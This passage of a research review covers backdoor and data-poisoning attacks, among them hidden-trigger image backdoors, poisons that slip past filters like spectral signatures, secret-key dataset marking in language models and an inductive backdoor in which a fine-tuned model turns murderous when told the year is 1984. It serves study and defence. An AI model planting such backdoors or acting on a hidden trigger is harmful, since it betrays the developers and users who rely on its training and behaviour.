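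The printed margins of error, 8 to 9 points, may also be too large. They match the formula √(p(1 − p)/24), where p is the average success rate. This formula is right when each of the 24 models either always or never makes the mistake. Most averages of 24 success rates vary less than that, so the true error may be smaller and the improvement may be real. The results show that these two simple adaptations fall far short of restoring the attack, but not whether they help a little or not at all.

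Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect adaptation to fail. If the defender moves each of p pixel values up or down at random, there are 2ᵖ possible patterns, and the attacker cannot prepare for all of them. For a CIFAR-10 picture, p is 3,072. But the attacker does not need to try every pattern, because poisons that work under a random sample may also work under most of the others, just as a classifier trained with random noise can cope with noise it has never seen. The main difficulty is finding changes within ε that remain effective after so much noise, if any exist.

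A stronger attacker could also retrain the surrogate with the defence switched on. Liu and colleagues describe changing only the augmentation step. Retraining made Sleeper Agent much more effective against undefended models, and it might also help against a defence.

### Newer methods and the attacks used to test them

Purification with generative models also works on small pixel changes, whatever their purpose. In one version, from *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the defender adds a limited amount of noise to each training image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise covers the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model restores a natural-looking picture without them. Another version moves each image in small, partly random steps towards pictures that a second kind of generative model scores as more natural.

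Neither version of purification requires knowing the trigger or finding the poisons, so purification is a natural candidate against hidden-trigger attacks. However, the main tests by Bhat and colleagues cover other attacks, including *Witches' Brew* with a pixel limit (ε) of 8. Sleeper Agent uses the same gradient-matching method as *Witches' Brew*, but its pixel limit is usually twice as large and it has to work on a whole class. Bhat and colleagues cite Sleeper Agent as an early backdoor with false labels, although its labels are correct.

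Audits of finished models have a similar gap. *LoRA as Oracle* describes a way to find a backdoor's target class without the training data. The auditor fits a small set of extra weights to each class in turn and looks for the class that needs an unusually small adjustment in a direction the model already favours. The tests used BadNets, two other attacks with false labels, and Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose poisons contain a faint trigger. The audit identified the target class in 96% of CIFAR-10 models when poisons made up 20% of the training data, but in only 42% when they made up 1%, the usual share for Sleeper Agent.

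## What changes when some trigger is allowed into the training data

Sleeper Agent needs a surrogate model and hundreds of poisons, and it works for only one source class. Comparing it with attacks that let some form of the trigger into the training data helps show which of these limitations come from hiding the trigger and which come from keeping the labels correct.

### Showing the patch

The smallest change would be to paste the patch on the poisoned images and keep their correct labels, which hardly worked for Turner and colleagues. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, got better results by poisoning images that are hard to classify. They chose images that a network often stopped classifying correctly during training, preferring those it confused with several classes. When they poisoned 1% of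 CIFAR-10, the success rate was 37.24% with randomly chosen images and 82.13% with the selected ones.

Sleeper Agent reached an attack success rate of 85.27% with the same share of poisoned images, none of which contained the patch, although its trigger only needed to work on images from one source class. With this share of poisoned images, an attacker seems to gain little by including an ordinary patch in them.

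### Training on one trigger and using another

An attacker can also put one version of the trigger in the training data and use a different one at test time. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that ordinary backdoors may fail if the trigger's appearance or position differs from the one used in training.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, showed that an attack's success depends on whether the trigger is stronger or weaker at testing than in training. In their TITIM procedure, they train a model on each strength of a trigger and test it on all the others. The table gives some of their success rates for a BadNets-style square on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned. An opacity of 1.0 means a solid square.

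| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.88% | 21.55% | 25.89% |
| 0.3 | 98.72% | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| 0.6 | 43.41% | 99.14% | 100.00% |
| 1.0 | 10.25% | 46.49% | 99.98% |

A model that learned a faint square also responded to a solid one, but the reverse was not true. Below a certain strength, the model hardly learned the trigger.

An attacker can partially hide the trigger by making it fainter in the training images than at test time. When Lin and colleagues lowered the trigger's opacity in training from 0.9 to 0.4 and tested with a solid square, the attack still succeeded 96.54% of the time. The share of poisoned images detected by spectral signatures fell from 98.60% to 12.80%.

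The pattern has exceptions. On photographs of faces, a model trained with an 8-pixel picture of a bomb gave the attacker's answer 99.79% of the time when the picture was that size, but only 34.11% of the time when it was 24 pixels. Lin and colleagues suggest that the 8-pixel and 24-pixel patches overlapped too little.

They also mixed two opacities in the training data to make the backdoor respond to a wider range. With one opacity, the best worst-case success rate was 10.61%. With half the poisons at 0.7 and half at 0.1, it was 92.77%. (The paper's abstract credits this result to opacities of 1.0 and 0.1, but its results table gives 66.98% for that pair.)

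In all these tests, the attacker changed only the strength of one pattern. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) put a single trigger, which they call the anchor, in the training data and then used a family of other patterns at test time. They use features to explain why this can work.

Let μ be the average features of images with the anchor on them, and suppose that at μ the target class's score exceeds every other score by at least γ. If moving one unit in feature space changes no score by more than L, the target class's lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit. The model therefore predicts the target class for any image whose features lie within γ/(2L) of μ.

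For a new trigger, let a be the distance between μ and the average features of images with that trigger, and let r be the distance from this new average within which nearly all of those images lie. The new trigger will work on nearly all images if

a + r < γ / (2L)

If γ is 12 and L is 1, the limit is 6. A trigger with a = 2 and r = 3 stays within this limit. A trigger with a = 4 and r = 3 might put some images 7 units away. The attack may still succeed on those images, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

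The attacker cannot measure these distances in the victim model, so Feng and colleagues use a surrogate model with a different architecture, trained on separate data. They first search for an anchor that draws images into a compact group well inside the target class's region. They then vary the anchor along a limited set of directions and keep the variants whose features stay close to that group. The guarantee holds for the victim model only if distances in the two models are similar enough.

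In the main test, the victim was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and 1% of the training images were poisoned with the anchor and a false label. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.1 percentage points.

| Trigger at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The anchor itself | 99.5% |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variants, filtered by their features | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variants | 91.4% |
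| Random variants, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variants outside the permitted directions | 10.1% |

Across five datasets, five architectures and three poisoning rates, the average success rate of the unseen triggers never fell below 90%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that matching features matter more than how the attacker generates the variants. Filtering the random variants raised their result from 75.0% to 93.5%, which supports this. But the evenly spread variants did almost as well, and the paper lists only a limit on their distance from the anchor and no check of their features, so staying close to the anchor may often be enough.

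In *Lilith*, as in a hidden-trigger attack, the training data does not contain the test triggers, but it does contain the anchor. The model learns to respond to the anchor directly. An inspector can look for both a pattern and false labels, neither of which is present in a hidden-trigger attack. The theory also covers correctly labelled poisons, but the main tests did not use them.

### Twenty poisons with a faint checkerboard

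The attack in *Checkerboard* keeps the labels correct and adds the same faint pattern to every poisoned image. The attacker takes a few photographs of the target class and alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixel values by ε in all three colour channels. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to a picture of any other class.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a pattern that reverses at every pixel stands out statistically even when it is too faint for a person to notice easily. The paper gives each possible pattern g, with a value between −1 and 1 at every pixel, the score

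λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum covers all pairs of adjacent pixels, the second covers all single pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. A two-by-two picture has four adjacent pairs, and its first sum is 0 for a uniform pattern, 8 for stripes and 16 for a checkerboard. Each pair can contribute at most 4, so the checkerboard has the highest possible score. The same argument holds for a picture of any size.

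The attacker therefore needs no surrogate model or training data to design the trigger, only some target-class images to put it on. Making the poisons took less than 0.1 seconds, whereas Sleeper Agent and other optimisation-based attacks generally took 1,000 to 100,000 seconds.

The paper compares the two attacks on four datasets, with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. CelebA-8 divides photographs of faces into eight classes by whether the person is wearing make-up, is smiling and has an open mouth. IN-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

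| Dataset | Poisons | Share of target class | ε | Checkerboard attack | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 10 | 95.72% | 0.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 10 | 96.39% | 1.00% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 10 | 100.00% | 36.10% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 16 | 83.76% | 0.00% |

A clean model assigned at most 5.20% of pictures with the checkerboard to the target class, so the poisons caused nearly all of the attack's success.

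The figures for Sleeper Agent probably understate what a hidden trigger can do. They come from a single pair of classes per dataset, and Sleeper Agent's success varies greatly between pairs. According to the paper, the test trigger had the same strength as the changes in training. If this applied to Sleeper Agent's patch, which normally appears in full colour, the patch would have been almost invisible. Souri and colleagues reported 44% on the full ImageNet with a similar number of poisons and the same ε, which is hard to reconcile with 0.00% on IN-100. Ordinary mistakes may explain part of the 36.10% on CelebA-8, because the source and target faces differed only in whether the person was smiling.

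Results from the hidden-trigger papers give a fairer comparison. With 25 poisons and an ε of 16, Sleeper Agent reached 13.44% on CIFAR-10 and Guided Diffusion Poisoning reached 35.28%. The checkerboard attack did far better with fewer poisons and smaller changes, even though it had to work on nine source classes instead of one. But its trigger covers the whole image, while the hidden-trigger patch covers about 6%.

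The gap is smaller with more poisons. With 500 poisons, the checkerboard attack reached 100% at an ε of 16. *Checkerboard* gives 61.3% for Sleeper Agent with its published settings, which is lower than Souri and colleagues' own result. Hiding the trigger therefore seems to reduce the attack's success most when there are only a few poisons.

One likely reason is that every checkerboard poison contains the exact pattern the attacker uses later. A single poison was enough for a 74.41% success rate. A hidden-trigger poison only approximates the effect of the patch, so the model may need many of them to learn what they have in common.

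The checkerboard can also be fainter in training than at test time, as Lin and colleagues found for other triggers. With 20 poisoned images and a trigger strength (ε) of 4 in training, the attack succeeded 37.47% of the time when the attacker used the same strength at test time and 95.92% when the attacker raised it to 10.

### Poisons among generated images

Developers with few photographs sometimes enlarge their training sets with a generative model, which makes several variants of each photograph. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested existing clean-label attacks on such variants. They used six small datasets with about 30 to 100 images per class and made four variants of each image with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The poisons made up 20% of the target class. Average success rates over the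 six datasets were:

| Attack | Original images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 25.31% | 18.35% |
| COMBAT | 22.70% | 7.86% |
| BadNets patch with correct labels | 5.96% | 7.21% |
| Sleeper Agent | 4.21% | 2.42% |

The success rate of COMBAT, which trains a network to produce a faint trigger for each image, fell by about two-thirds. Sleeper Agent also did worse, but it had barely worked on the original images, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of generated images. Xiang and colleagues made Sleeper Agent's poisons for one source class but measured success on all the non-target classes, which probably lowered its success rate on both the original and generated images. They did not test the original hidden-trigger attack.

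They attribute the losses to how a clean model responds to the poisons. If it still recognises the target class easily with the trigger added, a new model is less likely to learn the trigger. This explanation fits the results on a ten-class sample of ImageNet better than those on a set of pet photographs. On the ImageNet sample, a clean model's average confidence in the right class was 0.33 for poisoned originals and 0.45 for poisoned variants. On the pet photographs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.30, yet COMBAT's success fell from 18.08% to 4.40%.

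The theory behind it assumes that the changes the attacker makes at test time also occur in the poisons, so it does not cover hidden triggers.

Xiang and colleagues' own attack, InvLBA, adds the trigger while the generator is making the picture. It slightly rescales and shifts the generator's compressed version of the image, by amounts the attacker tuned on a surrogate model. Its average success rate was 71.74%.

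In these tests, the attacker could alter the generated images or the generation process. Someone who only publishes poisoned photographs would have less control, because the developer's generator would make new variants from them. Generating variants is much like purifying images with a diffusion model, so it may erase the small changes that hidden-trigger attacks depend on. Xiang and colleagues did not test this case.

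### What the attacker gets for hiding the trigger

An attack can get past people and common filters without hiding the trigger completely. When Xiang and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out the one InvLBA poison among five images, they were wrong 80.22% of the time, close to the 80% expected from guessing. In *Checkerboard*, the spectral signatures filter found none of the poisons, although the same filter more than halved Sleeper Agent's success with 500 poisons. Neural Cleanse also missed the checkerboard backdoor.

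The clearer benefit of keeping the trigger out of the training data is that the pattern stays secret until the attacker uses it. A defender who finds a checkerboard in the training data can prepare for it. *Checkerboard* describes a filter that estimates how much of the pattern each incoming picture contains and subtracts it. On CIFAR-10, this filter reduced the attack's success rate from 95.72% to 50.04% without lowering clean accuracy, but doubling the trigger's strength raised the rate back to 89.19%. Strong blurring reduced the success rate to nearly zero, but no longer did so when the attacker switched to a coarser checkerboard and used five times as many poisoned images.

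When the trigger is hidden, the defender has no copy of the pattern from which to build such a filter. But the trigger may not be completely hidden, since Dao and colleagues found that the poisoned images can carry faint traces of it.

An attacker who keeps the trigger out of the training data also has a freer choice of pattern. *Checkerboard* tested eight faint patterns with 20 poisons and an ε of 10. Random noise succeeded 0.64% of the time, a checkerboard of two-by-two blocks 33.93%, and a pixel-sized checkerboard 95.72%. To work with so few poisons, a faint trigger therefore has to suit the way models learn. Sleeper Agent, which hides its trigger, worked almost as well with a new random patch in every run as with its usual one. Its attacker could choose a patch that fits on a real object as a sticker, whereas a pattern that alternates at every pixel requires control over the image file.

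The attacker has to make this choice before creating the poisons. The patch stays secret only until someone notices it in use, and a defender could then block it. The attacker in *Lilith* gives up some secrecy at the start by putting the anchor in the data, but can switch to another trigger if the defender blocks the first.

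## Secret keys that a model learns without seeing them

A dataset owner can use gradient matching to find out whether someone else has trained a model on the data. Before publishing the dataset, the owner slightly changes a small part of it so that models trained on it learn a harmless response to a secret input. The published data does not contain that input, just as the training data in a hidden-trigger attack does not contain the trigger. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) developed this method for image classifiers. A taggant is a marker manufacturers add to a material to make it traceable.

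### Marking a set of photographs

The owner first makes several secret keys, each consisting of an image with random pixel values and a randomly chosen class. If the class is "French bulldog", the owner takes some correctly labelled photographs of French bulldogs and changes their pixel values by at most 16, so that their gradient matches that of the random image labelled "French bulldog". A model trained on these photographs should then rank "French bulldog" higher for the random image.

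Unlike a trigger, a key is a whole image, so it has no effect on anyone's photographs. The task is most similar to the one in *Witches' Brew*, where the attacker also matched the gradient of a single image. Static works much better as a key than a photograph does. In the main test, models recognised 87.5% of the static keys, compared with 27.5% when Bouaziz and colleagues used ordinary test photographs with random labels. This may be because ordinary training teaches a model the right answer for a photograph but very little about static.

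That test used ImageNet and a vision transformer called DeiT-small. The owner changed 0.1% of the training images, or about 1,300, to plant ten keys. The developer's model had the same architecture as the owner's surrogate but different random starting weights. The model counted as recognising a key if the secret class was among its ten most likely answers out of 1,000. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 64.2% whether or not the training data included the marked photographs.

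The secret class was the model's first answer for only 10% of the keys. That would be too low for an attacker who needed a particular answer, but an owner only needs the model to do clearly better than chance. With a tenth as many marked images, even the more lenient test found only 5% of the keys.

### The chance of a false accusation

A model that has never seen the marked data may still strongly prefer some classes when it is shown static. The owner chose the secret class at random, however, so it has only a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among such a model's ten most likely answers, whatever they are. For K keys and a chance p of matching each one, the probability of at least m matches is

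P(M ≥ m) = Σⱼ C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, for j from m to K

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j keys from K. With ten keys and p at 0.01, the probability of nine or more matches is about 10 × 0.01⁹, or 10⁻¹⁷. Ordinary backdoors do not allow this calculation, because nobody knows how often an innocent model would respond to a given patch.

Bouaziz and colleagues report a far smaller probability, about 10⁻⁶⁰, because they combined the results of four separately trained models. For an owner with one suspect model, the single-model figure is the relevant one.

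They also made 20 keys and kept the ten that worked best on their own surrogate. This weakens the guarantee slightly, since the surrogate may favour the same classes as other models trained on similar photographs. But there are only 184,756 ways to choose ten keys from 20, so the selection can't raise the probability by more than that factor. Even then, the probability of nine matches would be below 2 × 10⁻¹².

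The method is much less reliable when the developer trains differently from the owner:

| Owner's surrogate | Developer's model | Keys recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small, simple augmentation | DeiT-small, simple augmentation | 100% |
| DeiT-small, strong augmentation | DeiT-small, strong augmentation | 87.5% |
| DeiT-small, simple augmentation | DeiT-small, strong augmentation | 32.5% |
| DeiT-small, strong augmentation | DeiT-small, simple augmentation | 15% |
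| ResNet-18, simple augmentation | DeiT-small, strong augmentation | 10% |

Three matches out of ten would still be good evidence, because an innocent model would get that many only about once in 9,000 tests. A single match would be weak evidence, since an innocent model has almost a 10% chance of getting at least one. An owner who guesses the wrong family of networks therefore usually can't prove anything from one model.

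A developer who suspects that the data is marked would have trouble finding the marked images. A filter based on spectral clustering flagged 12.7% of the marked images, compared with 10.8% of all images. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2025) adapts the method to sound recordings, changing 1% of the data.

### Why text is harder to change

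Gradient matching on images relies on small changes, such as raising a pixel value from 120 to 121, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient can show which direction to move an embedding, but a small step in that direction almost never lands on another token's embedding. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰¹ texts of 256 tokens.

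Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, got around this by replacing one token at a time. They wanted a sentiment classifier to label any film review mentioning "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They started with negative sentences that contained the film's title and labelled them positive. They then simulated one training step, used the gradient to pick 50 promising replacements for a token, tested each one and kept the best. They repeated this until no token from the title was left.

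With 50 of these poisons in a training set of 67,439 examples, the model classified 49% of negative test sentences containing the title as positive. Poisons that contained the title succeeded every time. Accuracy on other reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The poisons do not contain the trigger, but many have false labels. For example, one that ends "is a big fat waste of time" is labeled "positive". The attack's practical advantage over a secret patch is that ordinary users write the trigger themselves, so the attacker doesn't need any access to the model after deployment.

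Wallace and colleagues also checked whether the attack worked by feature collision. Before poisoning, many of the poisons were further than ordinary training sentences from the sentences containing the title in the model's internal representation, so feature collision cannot be the whole explanation. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) later achieved higher success rates with more fluent poisons, on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

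### Winter Soldier: mixing tokens to get a gradient

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026; first version June 2025) adapts Data Taggants to text for training language models from scratch. The secret is a prompt of 256 random tokens followed by a response of one, five or ten random tokens. The dataset's owner wants a model trained on the dataset to give the response when it receives the prompt.

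Instead of swapping tokens one by one, the owner temporarily replaces each token of a poison with a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. Every position has a score for each token, and the computer turns these scores into weights π that add up to 1. The model then receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

e = Σᵥ πᵥ e(v)

Suppose there are only three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the average (0.3, 0.3). If the owner shifts 0.1 from the first token's weight to the second's, the average becomes (0.2, 0.4). Because the weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts, the owner can use ordinary gradient steps to adjust the scores until the gradient from training on the poisons matches the gradient of the secret.

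The difficulty is that the mixture is not a text. A poison could work well as a blend of three words and fail once the owner has to choose one of them. To reduce this risk, Bouaziz and colleagues used a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores before turning them into weights:

πᵥ = exp((Ψᵥ + Gᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((Ψᵤ + Gᵤ)/τ)

Ψᵥ is the score of token v, Gᵥ is the noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight usually falls on one token, so the mixture is close to a real choice. The noise changes which token gets that weight, so the scores have to work for a range of likely choices. After 200 updates, the owner draws actual tokens according to the scores and adds the resulting texts to the dataset.

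### How well the models learned the secrets

Bouaziz and colleagues made 64 poisons of 256 tokens for each secret and repeated them until the poisons made up 0.003% of the training tokens. They then trained new models from different random weights. The models with 135 million and 360 million parameters trained on 5 billion tokens, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion. The models scored about the same on standard language tests with and without the poisons.

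To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and checks whether the first response token is among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. The owner then adds the correct token to the prompt and checks the next one, so the model never has to produce the whole response by itself.

With five-token responses, the share of response tokens in the top 20 was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. These figures did not change when the developer fine-tuned the model on another billion clean tokens. Those tokens came from the same kind of source as the original data, so the result doesn't show whether a secret would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

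Putting the secret in the training data worked best, as it would in an ordinary backdoor. But a developer can stop a model from repeating passages of its training data, which would hide a secret planted this way. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried a simpler indirect method. For every pair of one prompt token and one response token, it places the two at their proper positions in otherwise random text. On the 360-million-parameter model, with four one-token secrets, the lowest probability that a model not trained on the poisoned data would do as well was 10⁻⁴ for this method and 10⁻¹⁴ for the optimised poisons. The optimised poisons therefore do more than make pairs of tokens appear together.

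The number of poisons seems to matter more than their share of the data. When the dataset grew from 5 billion to 20 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, the share of response tokens in the top 20 fell only from 25% to 20%. If this held for much larger datasets, an owner could mark a model with the same few poisons however much other text the developer added. But commercial models train on trillions of tokens, far more than this test used.

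### Working out the chance of a match

The guarantee works as it does in Data Taggants. A response token drawn at random from 49,136 has a chance of 20/49,136, or about 1 in 2,457, of being among an innocent model's 20 most likely tokens. For a five-token response, the probability of at least three matches is about

10 × (1/2,457)³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

because there are ten ways to choose three tokens from five. An innocent model would therefore pass this test about once in 1.5 billion tries.

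The best published result is a probability of 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵, for the largest model and four secrets with five response tokens each. Each match is so unlikely that a probability this small does not require matching all 20 tokens. Matching 17 would give about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

Small differences in the number of matches can look large in these probabilities. When the developer trained the smallest model, poisons made on the 135-million, 360-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models gave probabilities of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. These are the values for one, two and three matches out of four one-token secrets. Bouaziz and colleagues conclude that poisons from larger models work better on smaller ones, which may be true, but four secrets are too few to be sure. The probabilities measure how certain the owner can be that a particular model saw the data, not how reliably the method works.

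### What the owner must know, and what the poisons look like

The first version of the work, by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), assumed that the owner knew both the developer's architecture and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In the 2026 version, the owner still needs to know the tokenizer, but only has to know that the model is some kind of transformer, the standard design for language models. The tests across model sizes support this, although all three models were built in broadly the same way.

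Bouaziz and colleagues also tested a 360-million-parameter model with a different tokenizer, from Meta's Llama 3. On average, 59% of the response tokens were in the top 20, so the poisons can work without the right tokenizer. The guarantee then no longer holds, because tokens drawn evenly from one vocabulary are not evenly distributed when converted to another. An owner would have strong grounds for suspicion but could not calculate the exact probability of a false accusation.

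The poisons are also easy to recognise because they are strings of unrelated words and fragments. A public text-quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers added them directly to the training data, so the poisons didn't have to pass the filters that developers normally apply to web text. According to the paper, a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, would also remove them. Their average perplexity was 8.6, but the paper gives no figure for ordinary text, so it isn't clear how many good documents such a filter would discard.

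Parts of the secrets do appear in the poisons. Bouaziz and colleagues write that the two share no sequences of tokens, but in the example they print, the secret ends with "PA fulfil evolvedHop Walter", and the poisons contain both "PA fulfil evolved" and "evolvedHop Walter". A model could learn much of the order of the response from these overlapping pieces. However, the poisons do not contain the secret prompt followed by that response. In the paper's sample outputs, the response appears after the secret prompt but not after ordinary or random prompts, so the model seems to have learned the connection. The overlap doesn't affect the guarantee, since a model that wasn't trained on the poisons has not seen the pieces.

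An owner has to add the poisons before publishing the dataset, so the method can't protect text that is already public. The owner also has to train a language model to make the poisons, which Bouaziz and colleagues list as a limitation in the first version of their paper.

### When the model works out the trigger

A language model can also respond to a trigger that is missing from its training data by inferring the trigger from what it already knows. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, call this an inductive backdoor. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model to have the benevolent goals of the machine in *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the machine in the first film, which is set in that year.

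No one had to optimise the training texts for this. The model already knew the films, and the fine-tuning led it to act as a character whose goals depend on the year. Earlier experiments had shown that models can combine facts in this way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), a model fine-tuned on texts about Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German, answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found in *Out-of-Context Abduction* that GPT-4o could also reason in the other direction. After training on descriptions of fictional chatbots, it could name at least one of them from sample replies.

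The secrets in Winter Soldier are random tokens, so a model can't use general knowledge to guess them. The owner can choose any secret, but teaching it requires carefully optimised poisons that look like gibberish. With an inductive backdoor, the training texts can be ordinary sentences, with nothing in them that a quality filter would flag. But the attacker can only use triggers that the model can infer, and has to predict what it will infer from the data.
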